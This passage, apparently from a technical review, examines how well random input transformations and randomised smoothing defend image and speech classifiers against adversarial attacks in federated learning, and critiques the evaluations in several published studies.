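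Before fine-tuning, the transformations lowered clean accuracy and made the attack much less successful. After 30 epochs of fine-tuning on transformed images, clean accuracy was above 90%, but the attack succeeded almost every time. Stopping early would not have helped much, because robustness dropped sharply before the model recovered most of its accuracy.

A similar test on CIFAR-10 used Gaussian noise of increasing strength $\sigma$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker tried to make the model choose a specific wrong class. The table gives percentages.

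| Noise $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4 | 83.6 | 52.1 | 63.1 |
| 0.25 | 14.7 | 77.9 | 1.1 | 29.5 |
| 0.50 | 12.3 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| 1.00 | 10.1 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 12.3 |

The attack became more successful at every noise level after fine-tuning, as expected from the argument. However, the low success rates before fine-tuning are weak evidence of robustness. A model that scores 10–15% on ten classes does little better than guessing, and an attacker can hardly control its answers when they barely depend on the image.

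The last column shows that even after fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on only 12–30% of images at the three higher noise levels, whereas fine-tuning made the BaRT subset nearly useless. The tests used different datasets and models, but the gap is large, and it is what we would expect if tolerance of Gaussian noise is useful in itself.

### When the attacker needs to average over draws

Researchers had assumed that a random defence defeats ordinary PGD and that the attacker must average the gradient over several random draws at each step, a method called expectation over transformation. Gao and colleagues repeated published attacks with one draw per step, changing only the number and size of the steps. They measured an attack's computation by the number of gradients it computes, which is steps times draws.

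| Defence | Gradients, with averaging | Success | Gradients, one draw per step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping (Guo and colleagues) | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

The simpler attack also succeeded against two other defences that are not random input transformations, with success rates of 98.4% and 96.1%. PGD makes a new draw at every step, so with many small steps it averages over the draws. Random rotation by up to 90 degrees in either direction was just as weak. Fifty steps with one draw each and ten steps with five draws each both succeeded on every ImageNet image.

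Averaging gradients over several noise draws helped when the noise was strong. Against Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ on ImageNet, a targeted attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, while one with 1,000 steps and one draw per step used the same number of gradients and succeeded on 34.8%. At $\sigma = 0.25$, ordinary PGD did well if it ran for more steps.

These results show that a malicious client can attack with less computation. The 200 gradients that broke random resizing are less than a tenth of what a client with 500 images computes in one round of five passes. The results also mean that when PGD with one draw per step fails, the cause may be that the attacker's steps were too large.

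### The consequence for federated training

When clients transform their images in both training and classification, the global model is like the fine-tuned models. Each client's update makes the model a little more tolerant of the transformation, and the server averages those updates into the global model. Clean accuracy should recover, and the random draw at inference should protect less. This is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues ran all their experiments centrally, but the argument does not depend on where the training data are stored.

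Transforming inputs only at inference keeps the variation but lowers clean accuracy. A mild transformation such as JPEG at quality 80 lowers it only slightly, because the ordinary model already tolerates the compression on most images. For the same reason, the compression should add little protection against an attacker who accounts for it, which fits the near-total failure of JPEG in Zhang and Gao's final test. Federated models may acquire this tolerance without anyone planning it, since phones usually store photographs as JPEG files and their settings differ.

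A malicious client can measure the global model's tolerance to the transformation directly by passing its own images through it many times and counting how often the model changes its answer. Gao and colleagues recommend this check to attackers, and a defender could use it before deployment. If the answers rarely change, the randomness can't be contributing much to the defence.

Clients could also recover accuracy without retraining the classifier, by adding a second model that cleans the transformed image. DiffPure, a defence from the same year, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Gao and colleagues expect it to face the same trade-off, but they couldn't test this properly because attacking one batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their graphics card.

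Random preprocessing still hinders an outsider who can make only a few queries. An outsider who works out which transformations the system uses, however, can average over them locally, unless the set changes over time. Gao and colleagues report in their blog post *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* that they found no evidence that these defences, apart from randomised smoothing, work against white-box attackers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), an earlier study of thirteen defences, concluded that defences rarely benefit from randomness unless they use it in a principled way.

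### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved what became the standard guarantee. Their method turns any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when Gaussian noise is added to every pixel value:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

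Suppose $f$ picks the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation whose $\ell_2$ norm is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $f$ answers "cat" on 90% of noisy copies and "dog" on the other 10%, the certified radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$. No attack of that size can change the answer, however much the attacker knows.

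The proof for two classes looks for the worst classifier that fits the observed 90%. Among all classifiers that answer "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies of $x$, the one that does so least often after the attacker adds $\delta$ has a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$. It still answers "cat" with probability

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

For a perturbation of norm 0.5, this is $\Phi(1.28-1)$, or about 61%, so "cat" keeps its majority. At a norm of 0.64, the value falls to 50% and the guarantee ends. The bound is tight, meaning nobody can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

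The guarantee is compatible with Gao and colleagues' argument, even though a high $p_A$ means that the model tolerates the noise, because the model learns to tolerate different things in each case. Gaussian noise moves the image in every direction, including whichever one the attacker would choose, so a model that gives the same answer throughout the noise leaves little room for a small perturbation to change it. But a model can give the same answer for all of Xie and colleagues' 12,528 resizing patterns and still change it when an attacker alters the pixels slightly.

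Majority voting also behaves differently in the toy problem than in neural networks. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear classifier returns the same classifier, so the vote in the toy problem gave back the undefended model. Neural networks aren't linear, so the vote can move their decision boundary.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report the following, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

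| $\ell_2$ radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy (%) | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 67 | 57 | 57 | 44 |
| Noise $\sigma$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

These radii are small compared with the changes allowed in most attack studies. An $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels to one pixel or 8 levels to 1,000 pixels. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8 levels gives a norm of about 12, four times the largest radius in the table. For a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image, the norm is 1.7. Smoothing can certify this radius, but with $\sigma = 0.5$ the model would have to give the same label to more than 99.97% of noisy copies.

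Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so a device estimates it by sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure. The device classifies 100,000 noisy copies, calculates a lower confidence bound on $p_A$ with a 0.1% chance of error, and abstains if the bound is 0.5 or less. In the cat example, the radius hardly changes, at 0.63, with 90,000 votes out of 100,000, but falls below 0.4 with 90 out of 100. A phone that takes 10 milliseconds per classification would need about 17 minutes to certify one image with 100,000 copies, so certification suits checks on a test set better than everyday use.

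The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct. It covers one image at a time, so a client that certifies its own test photographs has no guarantee about its next one. According to *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025), research on guarantees for a whole distribution of inputs is still scarce.

### Why rounding or JPEG alone gives no certificate

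The proof works because, when the perturbation is small, adding noise to the clean image and to the attacked image produces two distributions that largely overlap, so the model's average prediction can't differ much between them. The same argument fails for bit-depth reduction and JPEG, which are deterministic and turn each image into a single output. If the two outputs differ at all, the model's prediction on one doesn't limit its prediction on the other.

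Choosing the settings at random doesn't solve this. If a device picks a bit depth from 2 to 5, the clean image and the attacked image each have four possible versions. Usually the two sets have no version in common, so even a unanimous vote over the clean versions guarantees nothing about the vote over the attacked ones.

The one trivial exception is an image whose pixel values all lie too far from a rounding boundary for the attacker to push them across, such as a black and white digit under one-bit rounding. Photographs practically never meet this condition under 3-bit rounding with a budget of 8/255, because all 3,072 values would have to be out of reach of a boundary, and about 44% are within reach if the values are evenly spread.

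The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so a designer can add the noise first, then compress or round the noisy image and classify the result. The transformation becomes part of $f$, and the certificate still holds. JPEG compression might help if it removes some of the noise and raises $p_A$, but the guarantee comes entirely from the noise. If the device instead rounds first and then adds noise, the certificate covers changes to the rounded image, which can be larger than the change the attacker made.

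Researchers have also extended smoothing to random transformations other than noise. DeformRS, which certifies models against deformations, rotates the input by random angles and averages the model's answers. The certificate covers rotations up to a certain angle but not pixel perturbations. By the same logic, randomising the JPEG quality could at best certify a model against changes in JPEG quality, which is not what the attacker changes.

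### Certified smoothing in federated experiments

A certificate holds even if the attacker has the weights, the code and unlimited computing power, so it protects against a malicious client, which random preprocessing does not. It also holds however $f$ was trained, because the theorem makes no assumption about training. If clients skipped the noise in training, the radii would probably shrink, but the smaller radii would show up when a device computes them.

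Chen, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) compared federated with central training in *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing*. They simulated 1,000 devices with 500 CIFAR-10 images each and sampled 10% of the devices in each of 150 rounds. Each sampled device generated adversarial images against the smoothed version of its local model, using two noise samples and two PGD steps, then added noise to the images and trained on them. The model was an AlexNet, a small, old network.

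Certified accuracy was slightly lower than with central training, and the gap looked much the same across noise levels. Uneven data made almost no difference, but half of each device's images came from one class and the rest from the other nine, which is much milder than giving each client two classes. CIFAR-10 also has only 50,000 training images, so with 1,000 devices holding 500 each, each image was on about ten devices on average. The results may be somewhat optimistic because real clients rarely overlap like that.

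Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Ordinary training gave poor certified accuracy, and adversarial training without noise was not much better. For a certificate, then, clients have to train with the noise, even if they use federated adversarial training. Estimating the attack's gradient from the model's outputs alone, with no backward pass, made training two to three times faster with nearly the same certified accuracy. That speedup would matter on a phone.

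*Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) tests whether clients benefit from federation by comparing a ResNet-18 trained by federated averaging with models that each client trained alone. The experiments divided CIFAR-10 evenly and at random among different numbers of clients. All the models were trained on randomly rotated images, and the certificates covered rotation. Certification used 100,000 draws for each of 500 test images per client.

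| Clients | Training images per client | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12,500 | Local training can be enough |
| 10 | 5,000 | Federated training better, by over 20% at best |
| 20 | 2,500 | Federated training better, by over 20% at best |

Averaging helped because it gave each client the benefit of the others' images, and five thousand images or fewer were too few to train a model that stays accurate under random rotation. Local models also differed more in quality, with a wide gap between the best and worst clients even though all had the same amount and mix of data. That even split favours local training, and Alfarra and colleagues left uneven data for later work. They report most results as curves, so a finer comparison isn't possible.

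In a second experiment, ten clients trained a global model together without regard to robustness. Each client then fine-tuned it for a few epochs on its own images, applying the random change it wanted protection against (pixel noise, rotation or translation). When the changes were small, these personalised models had clearly higher certified accuracy than models the clients had trained robustly from scratch on local data, and they took much less computation to train. With larger changes the two were about equal, but with 100 clients and 500 images each, the personalised models were well ahead again.

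This suggests that weak devices could do less computation if the federation trained an ordinary model and each client added the noise training at the end. But a client's model loses robustness if it moves too far from the global model. Alfarra and colleagues also tried a mixture that lets each client's model drift from the average by an adjustable amount. On CIFAR-10 with rotation and translation, nearly every setting beat the plain global model, and the one that kept clients closest to the average did best.

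## Federated experiments that compare models with and without a transformation

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures what bit-depth reduction, local smoothing and JPEG compression each contribute in a federated system. This would require training one global model, adding the transformations one at a time, and attacking the model through each of them. Guo and colleagues tested five transformations separately, but on centrally trained networks. CASCADENCE, a federated defence, combines JPEG compression and smoothing with other defences.

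The existing federated comparisons use other changes to the images: random resizing and padding, Gaussian noise, a secret reordering of the pixels, and degraded or distorted training data. In the three studies that changed inputs at inference, the attacks did not account for the change, so the reported figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy against an attacker who does.

### Random resizing with and without adversarial training

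Chang, Laridi and colleagues (2022) made the most complete comparison in *Robust Federated Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Speech Emotion Recognition*. They tested a federated model with random resizing, adversarial training, both and neither. The model had to recognise seven emotions in 9,365 short recordings of 68 Italian speakers. They converted each recording into a spectrogram, an image of how strong each frequency is over time, which a convolutional network can process like a greyscale photograph.

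The spectrograms measured 373 time steps by 64 frequency bands. At inference, the method enlarged each one to a random size of up to 379 by 65 and placed it at a random position on a 380 by 66 canvas. This is the method of Xie and colleagues on a much smaller scale. It allows 35 × 5 = 175 patterns of size and position, compared with 12,528 for the original, and enlarges each spectrogram by at most 2% in either direction.

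For adversarial training, each client used the latest global model to alter a random half of its clips in every round, and weighted both halves equally in the loss. Chang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three attacks and tested each model only against the attack used in its training. FGSM and PGD had the same perturbation budget, and PGD took only five steps.

The table gives unweighted average recall after 300 rounds. This is the percentage of clips of each emotion that the model labels correctly, averaged over the seven emotions. For the adversarially trained models, the clean column gives the range over the three models.

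| Training | Random resizing at inference | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 94.08 | 20.82 | 9.96 | 2.96 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 92.75 | 47.91 | 41.55 | 71.34 |
| Adversarial | No | 95.2–96.0 | 89.72 | 87.31 | 1.98 |
| Adversarial | Yes | 94.6–95.3 | 90.15 | 89.20 | 72.32 |

Random resizing lowered the ordinary model's clean recall by 1.3 points and raised its recall under PGD by 32 points. If the attacker never adapted, resizing would raise overall recall once more than about 4% of inputs were adversarial. But the enlargement is so slight that the gain, like that from JPEG compression at quality 100, probably reflects how closely the attacks fit the exact input more than the strength of the defence.

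For adversarially trained models, resizing added 0.4 points against FGSM and 1.9 against PGD. The test set has 1,874 clips, so the 0.4-point gain is about eight clips, which could easily be chance. When Chang and colleagues compared the adversarially trained models over many rounds, they saw no improvement from resizing under either attack. In the FGSM comparison, resizing also reduced clean recall by 0.7 points, so even if the 0.4-point gain is real, resizing would raise overall recall only if more than about 60% of inputs were adversarial.

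DeepFool produced the opposite pattern. Adversarial training did not help against it, while resizing raised recall from about 2% to over 70% with either kind of training. DeepFool keeps adjusting the input until the model misclassifies it, so low recall is almost guaranteed, and the size of the perturbation would be a better measure of robustness. Chang and colleagues attribute the gain from resizing to DeepFool's perturbations fitting the attacked model too closely. An attacker could probably undo most of that gain by pushing each input a little further past the decision boundary.

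None of the three attacks took the resizing into account. Chang and colleagues call them white-box, but they built the adversarial examples against the model alone and resized them afterwards. They also cite the paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner on obfuscated gradients as a reason to avoid denoising defences, although the attacks in that paper also reduced the accuracy of random resizing and padding to 0% on ImageNet. With only 175 patterns here, an attacker could average the gradient over all of them at each step. Accuracy under PGD would then probably fall from 41.55% towards the undefended model's 9.96%.

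The adversarially trained models should lose less, because most of their recall doesn't depend on the resizing. However, their results look somewhat too good, since adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy and here it raised it. One possible reason is that the same speakers appear in the training and test sets, which makes the task easier. An earlier centrally trained model for the same recordings, tested on speakers it had never heard, reached at most 86.7% on clean clips and 82.1% under FGSM. Chang and colleagues warn against comparing the two models' results because the splits differ, so their experiment can't show whether random resizing works better or worse after federated training than after central training. They don't report the number of clients, and they leave clients with differing data to future work.

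### Scrambled pixels, noise and adversarial training

Kumar, Mitra and Mohan (2024), in *Revamping Federated Learning Security from a Defender's Perspective*, compared three defences with an undefended federated model on several image datasets. Their own two-step defence, Federated Cryptography Defense (FCD), rearranges each image in the same secret way.

1. Transpose the image, so that columns become rows.
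2. Reorder the rows according to a secret key, a random ordering of the numbers from 0 to $h-1$, where $h$ is the image height.

The server creates the key and sends it to every client. The clients train on scrambled images, and the server scrambles each test image, attacked or not, before the model classifies it. The scrambling, which Kumar and colleagues call encryption, only moves pixels and leaves their values unchanged. FCD therefore destroys no information, unlike rounding or JPEG. It also uses the same key for every image, whereas a stochastic transformation makes a new random draw for each one.

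Scrambling makes the images harder to learn because neighbouring pixels in a row end up far apart. To compensate, each client first trains a "teacher" model on its normal images, then penalises the federated model for disagreeing with the teacher. On CIFAR-10, FCD reached 73.4% clean accuracy without the teacher and 77.3% with it, compared with 82.1% for the undefended model. Kumar and colleagues did not test FCD under attack without the teacher, so we can't tell how much of its robustness comes from the teacher and how much from the scrambling.

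They used adversarial training and randomised smoothing as comparison methods. The adversarial training was very light, with one adversarial example per batch of 64, whereas the usual starting point is half the batch. For smoothing, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training and test images. They reported accuracy under attack but no certified radii, so the experiment tests noise as a kind of random preprocessing and does not evaluate smoothing's certified robustness.

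The attack, M-SimBA, needs only the model's confidence scores. It adds a random perturbation, checks whether the model's prediction has moved closer to a wrong class, and reverses or redraws the perturbation if it hasn't. Kumar and colleagues call this "evasion data poisoning", but it changes only test inputs.

They measured how many percentage points of accuracy the attack removed, so lower numbers are better. The next table shows the results when the attacker altered every test image. In the first four rows, the images were divided evenly among the clients.

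| Dataset | Clients | No defence | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise | Scrambling (FCD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 25 | 81.6 | 17.1 | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| KBTS (Belgian traffic signs) | 25 | 48.4 | 35.4 | 87.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100, 40 per round | 58.5 | 46.2 | 65.3 | 13.0 |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 10,000, 100 per round | 58.2 | 36.7 | 56.9 | 13.0 |
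| CIFAR-100 | 100, 40 per round | 48.1 | 31.9 | 35.2 | 23.2 |

Gaussian noise helped a lot on the German signs in every setting. On the Belgian signs, it helped with three or five clients but did worse than no defence in all 18 settings with ten or more. It did worse than no defence in 5 of 12 settings on CIFAR-10 and in 6 of 12 on EMNIST, where the difference was often only a point or two.

The drop in accuracy also understates the problem, because the models trained with noise had lower clean accuracy. Subtracting the CIFAR-10 drops in the table from the separately reported clean accuracies leaves about 24% accuracy under attack with no defence, 32% with adversarial training, 64% with scrambling and 11% with noise, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

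Kumar and colleagues attribute the poor results on the Belgian signs to a shortage of training data. That dataset has 6,978 images in 62 classes, so with 25 clients and 80% of the images used for training, each client has about 220 images, or fewer than four per class on average. Noisy images take longer to learn from, and a client with so few examples may never learn to recognise signs despite the noise. If so, the number of images per client matters at least as much as the noise level, and central experiments on large datasets would hardly reveal this.

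Some of the reported accuracy drops look too large to come from the attack alone. In other tests the attacker altered only 30% of the images, which can lower accuracy on the whole test set by at most 30 points, apart from small fluctuations caused by random noise. Yet on the Belgian signs with 25 clients, the drop was 46.9 points without a defence and 85.9 with noise. Without a defence, the drop was also larger when the attacker altered 30% of the images than when it altered 50%. Part of these drops may come from something else, such as a comparison with clean accuracy from a different setting. I trust the broad finding that noise is unreliable when each client has little data more than any single number.

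### Why the scrambling results are weak evidence

FCD lost the least accuracy in every row of the table, but the attack may have stopped too early to test it. In Kumar and colleagues' printed algorithm, the attacker gives the unscrambled image to the global model and stops as soon as the model misclassifies it. A model trained only on scrambled images would probably misclassify most normal ones immediately, so the search would end after one random step. The server would then scramble and classify an image altered by little more than random noise. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, the small drops in accuracy are weak evidence of resistance to a real attack.

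An outsider who can query the complete system, including the scrambling, can search for a perturbation without learning the key. The system moves each pixel to the same new position every time, so its confidence scores respond to changes in the original image just as an ordinary model's would.

A malicious client has an even easier task because the server has sent it the key. It can scramble its own images, compute exact gradients, and move the perturbation back to the original pixel positions. Reordering pixels doesn't change the perturbation's $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ norm, so the perturbation stays within the attacker's budget. Kumar and colleagues place their attacker at the server, which generates the key, yet assume the attacker can see neither the key nor the weights.

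They discuss two adaptive attacks but test neither. In one, the attacker guesses a key and builds the perturbation for that guess. In the other, the attacker averages gradients over several guessed keys, which resembles expectation over transformation. They argue that the guesses would have to be close to the real key, which is very unlikely with so many possible orderings. They also point out that the backward approximation that broke many defences relies on $T(x) \approx x$, and a scrambled image looks nothing like the original. Both arguments are reasonable for an outsider who has the weights but not the key, but an attacker who has the key doesn't need to guess or approximate.

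As a further protection, Kumar and colleagues suggest scrambling the image several times with different keys. Writing $P_i$ for the matrix that reorders rows according to key $i$, two rounds give

$$P_2\,(P_1 x^\top)^\top = P_2\, x\, P_1^\top$$

which reorders the rows with one key and the columns with the other. A third round gives $P_3P_1\,x^\top P_2^\top$. This is again one reordering of the rows and one of the columns, so for a square image, a third or a hundredth key adds no kind of scrambling that two keys and a transposition couldn't already produce.

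All three defences needed little extra computation. The undefended system took about 485 seconds, compared with 510 for noise, 565 for scrambling and 607 for adversarial training. The gap between noise and adversarial training would be much wider if clients altered half of each batch with ten-step PGD.

### Noise added to adversarially trained models

In *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2023) report that noise did better when clients combined it with more thorough adversarial training. They trained a modified ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD examples and copies of the images with Gaussian noise, and they added noise to every test image. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 levels on the 0–255 scale, which is about three times the attacker's budget of 8. They also softened the training labels slightly, which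 discourages overconfident predictions.

Only the central training experiments compared models with and without noise. All the federated models used noise. They were trained for 100 rounds on evenly split data, with every client taking part in each round. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Noise in training and at inference | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
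| Central | No | 78.17 | 47.05 | | | |
| Central | Yes | 78.65 | 65.41 | | 81 | 83 |
| 5 clients | Yes | 80.76 | 63.07 | 71 | 81 | 79 |
| 10 clients | Yes | 66.23 | 51.51 | 77 | 76 | 76 |

Adding noise raised the central model's accuracy against FGSM by 18 points without lowering its clean accuracy. The experiment added noise in both training and inference, so the gain could come from either. The federated model with five clients did almost as well as the central one. With ten clients, clean accuracy and accuracy against FGSM were both more than 11 points lower than with five. This suggests that the result doesn't carry over easily to larger federations, but the number of rounds was fixed, so the ten-client model may have needed more training.

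The other columns are harder to believe. The ten-client model scored 77% under PGD but only 66% on clean images, yet accuracy under attack should never exceed clean accuracy if the attacker can leave an image unchanged. PGD also reduced accuracy less than one-step FGSM did, which is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. Most of these scores are whole percentages, so they may come from a small sample of images that were easier to classify.

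The attacker again ignored the noise. Dang and colleagues assume an attacker with complete access to the global model, but they add the noise to finished adversarial images, hoping to distort the calculated perturbation. Gao and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model through similar noise and fooled it on most images. That model had no adversarial training, so Dang and colleagues' noise-trained models should resist such an attack better, but probably because of their adversarial training.

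In a follow-up, *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025), Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues keep the noise at inference and raise accuracy against FGSM in the centralised setting to 67.96%, with 77.08% on clean images. They acknowledge in the introduction that randomisation, detection and filtering have failed against stronger and adaptive attacks, and that of these approaches only adversarial training still works. Their own use of noise therefore also needs to be tested against such attacks.

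### Degraded images in client training data

Clients can also train on altered images without transforming anything at inference. In *Robust Smart Home Face Recognition under Starving Federated Data*, Roh and Fang (2022) simulated this by sharing 17,534 photographs of 105 celebrities among five clients and training a ResNet-34 for ten rounds. In the degraded versions of the experiment, two clients held only images that had been reduced from 224 by 224 pixels to 128 by 128, darkened, or brightened. In each round, some clients also trained on adversarial examples from a fast one-step attack.

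The study tested adversarial examples from one-step attacks and from Square, a black-box attack that uses random search and needs no gradients. All attacks had a budget of 8/255. The table shows the runs in which two clients per round trained adversarially, with adversarial examples making up half of each of their batches.

| Images held by two of the five clients | Clean | FGSM | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
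| Normal | 83.1 | 66.7 | 71.0 |
| Reduced to 128 by 128 | 76.5 | 60.7 | 64.5 |
| Darkened | 65.6 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| Brightened | 57.4 | 67.8 | 66.4 |

Reducing the resolution made the model worse on both clean and attacked images, and the same happened when one, three or four clients trained adversarially. This is the degradation closest to smoothing, since shrinking an image also discards fine detail. Darkening raised accuracy under FGSM by 4 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 17 points. Roh and Fang suggest that brightness changes act as extra training against attacks because, like adversarial perturbations, they add to the values of individual pixels.

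I doubt that explanation, because many of the reported robust scores can't be right. With bright images and three clients training adversarially, the model scored 18.7% on clean photographs and 68.7% under FGSM. Part of this gap could arise because FGSM's one-step perturbation depends on the correct label, and the model may have learned to recognise the traces it leaves in the image. That wouldn't explain why accuracy under Square also exceeded clean accuracy, since Square leaves no such clue to the label and shouldn't correct wrong answers. The attacked and clean tests may have used different images or model settings.

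Some of the lost accuracy could also come from an uneven split of the data. The runs with normal images divided the data evenly among clients, whereas the runs with degraded images gave clients different amounts and mixtures of data and picked four of the five clients in each round. A fairer test would keep the clients' shares identical and change only the image quality.

### Random posterising at the server

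*DART*, a method from 2026, moves the random transformations from the clients to the server. The transformations include posterising (bit-depth reduction), rotation, translation, shearing and equalising the brightness. After averaging the client updates, the server trains the global model on randomly transformed images from a public, unlabelled set, while keeping its predictions close to those of the model it started from.

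The altered images come from AugMix, an existing augmentation method. For each image $x$, it builds three chains of one to three random operations and blends their outputs with the original:

$$x_{\text{aug}} = \eta\,x + (1-\eta)\sum_{i=1}^{3} m_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

The weights $\eta$ and $m_i$ are also random, and the three $m_i$ sum to one. Posterising is only one part of a random mixture, so the results can't show how much it contributes.

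Robust accuracy in these results is accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as fog, sensor noise and motion blur. The corruptions do not depend on the model, so high accuracy on them is not evidence of robustness to an attacker. The table compares ordinary federated averaging with and without DART. A smaller split parameter means the clients' data differ more.

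| Split parameter | Clean, without | Clean, with | Corrupted, without | Corrupted, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.3 | 89.2 | 70.5 | 77.4 |
| 10 | 89.5 | 88.3 | 69.6 | 75.8 |
| 1 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 65.6 | 68.4 |
| 0.1 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 37.1 | 32.9 |

DART helped when the clients' data were similar, and the gain shrank as they became more different. At the most uneven split, it lowered accuracy on corrupted images for three of the four federated training methods. With FedProx, which keeps client models close to the global one, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 58.7%. The results at this split varied a lot between runs. For federated averaging, the standard deviations were over 10 points, so a drop of 4 points may be due to chance. One plausible reason for the failures is that the global model was already poor, and the server was training the new version to imitate it.

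Leaving augmentation to the server saves client computation. On a small NVIDIA computer standing in for a client device, a training batch took 0.39 seconds with ordinary federated averaging and 1.02 seconds when the client applied AugMix itself. Clients that did their own augmentation eventually overtook DART, but only after more than about 2,200 seconds of training per client.

CIFAR-10-C includes JPEG compression and Gaussian blur as separate corruptions, so the results also show roughly how much accuracy a federated model loses on these transformations when it isn't prepared for them. With the most even split, federated averaging scored 90.3% on clean images, 77.7% on JPEG-compressed ones and 67.6% on blurred ones. The benchmark combines several strengths of each corruption, so the losses of 13 and 23 points don't correspond to any one setting, and a defender could choose a milder one.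 DART, which trains on one set of random distortions, raised accuracy to 82.6% on blurred images but only to 79.2% on JPEG images.

A client that blurred its inputs at inference would lose much less accuracy with the DART model, but by Gao and colleagues' argument it would probably also gain less protection.

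## A federated test of JPEG compression and smoothing combined with other defences

*CASCADENCE* (Hashmi, Shukla and Bhunia, 2026) proposes a federated defence of the same name, which has four versions. One version applies a Gaussian filter, a Fourier filter and JPEG compression to each image, then adds random noise. With two of ten clients under attack, this version reached 97.34% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 49.74% for an undefended model. The paper's headline figure of 98.21% came from another version, which does not use JPEG compression.

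Neither figure measures robust accuracy. The two attacked clients scored about 10% in all four versions, and the best defended models under attack scored higher than the undefended model did without an attack (90.87%).

### The attacker and the set-up

The attacker in this threat model alters images before they reach the client, for example at a data supplier, but does not control any client's device, model or training code. Hashmi and colleagues therefore have each client apply the filters first, to remove the perturbation before computing its update. They use PGD, which needs the model's gradients, but do not explain how an outside supplier would get the weights. Elsewhere they describe "adversarial clients" that alter their own training data, which is a different threat because such a client could skip the filters.

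The experiments used MNIST, with 6,000 training images for each of ten clients, and ten epochs of federated averaging. The attacker targeted clients 3 and 6, a 20% share that Hashmi and colleagues chose as strong but realistic. During training, PGD took 40 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 1.0 on pixel values between 0 and 1, and at inference it took ten steps with the same budget. They chose this budget to test the defence under extreme conditions.

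They first attacked the undefended system in three ways. Altering only the training images lowered global accuracy to 75.39% in one table, although the log of the same experiment ends at 87.08%. Altering only the test images lowered accuracy to 86.82%, and altering both lowered it to 49.74%. In the training attack, clients 3 and 6 lost 14.1 and 6.6 points, but the largest loss, 17.8 points, was at client 8, which was not under attack. Differences of several points between clients may therefore be unrelated to the attack.

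### Four chains of defences

All four configurations begin with the same two filters.

| Configuration | After the Gaussian and Fourier filters |
|---|---|
| A | Adversarial training, differential privacy |
| B | JPEG compression, randomised smoothing |
| C | Differential privacy, adversarial logit pairing |
| D | Three models that vote, adversarial training |

Differential privacy adds noise to the gradients during training so that no single image has much influence on the model. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the model when its raw class scores differ between a clean image and its attacked copy.

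Configuration B computes

$$x_{\text{defended}} = \mathrm{RS}\big(\mathrm{JPEG}(\mathrm{DFT}(\mathrm{GF}(x)))\big)$$

The Gaussian filter (GF) blurs the image. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) step then rewrites the whole image as a sum of waves, much as JPEG does for each 8-by-8 block, and deletes some of them. Hashmi and colleagues describe the deletion both as removing high frequencies and as removing weak components, which are different operations because a weak component can have any frequency. Randomised smoothing (RS) follows the JPEG compression.

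The paper gives no values for the blur width, the Fourier threshold, the JPEG quality or the noise level, so nobody could reproduce configuration B from the description. Its JPEG "quality factor" is the share of the file size that compression saves, not the setting a user chooses. It also reports no certified radii for the smoothing. Because the noise is added after the filters, a certificate would only cover changes to the filtered image.

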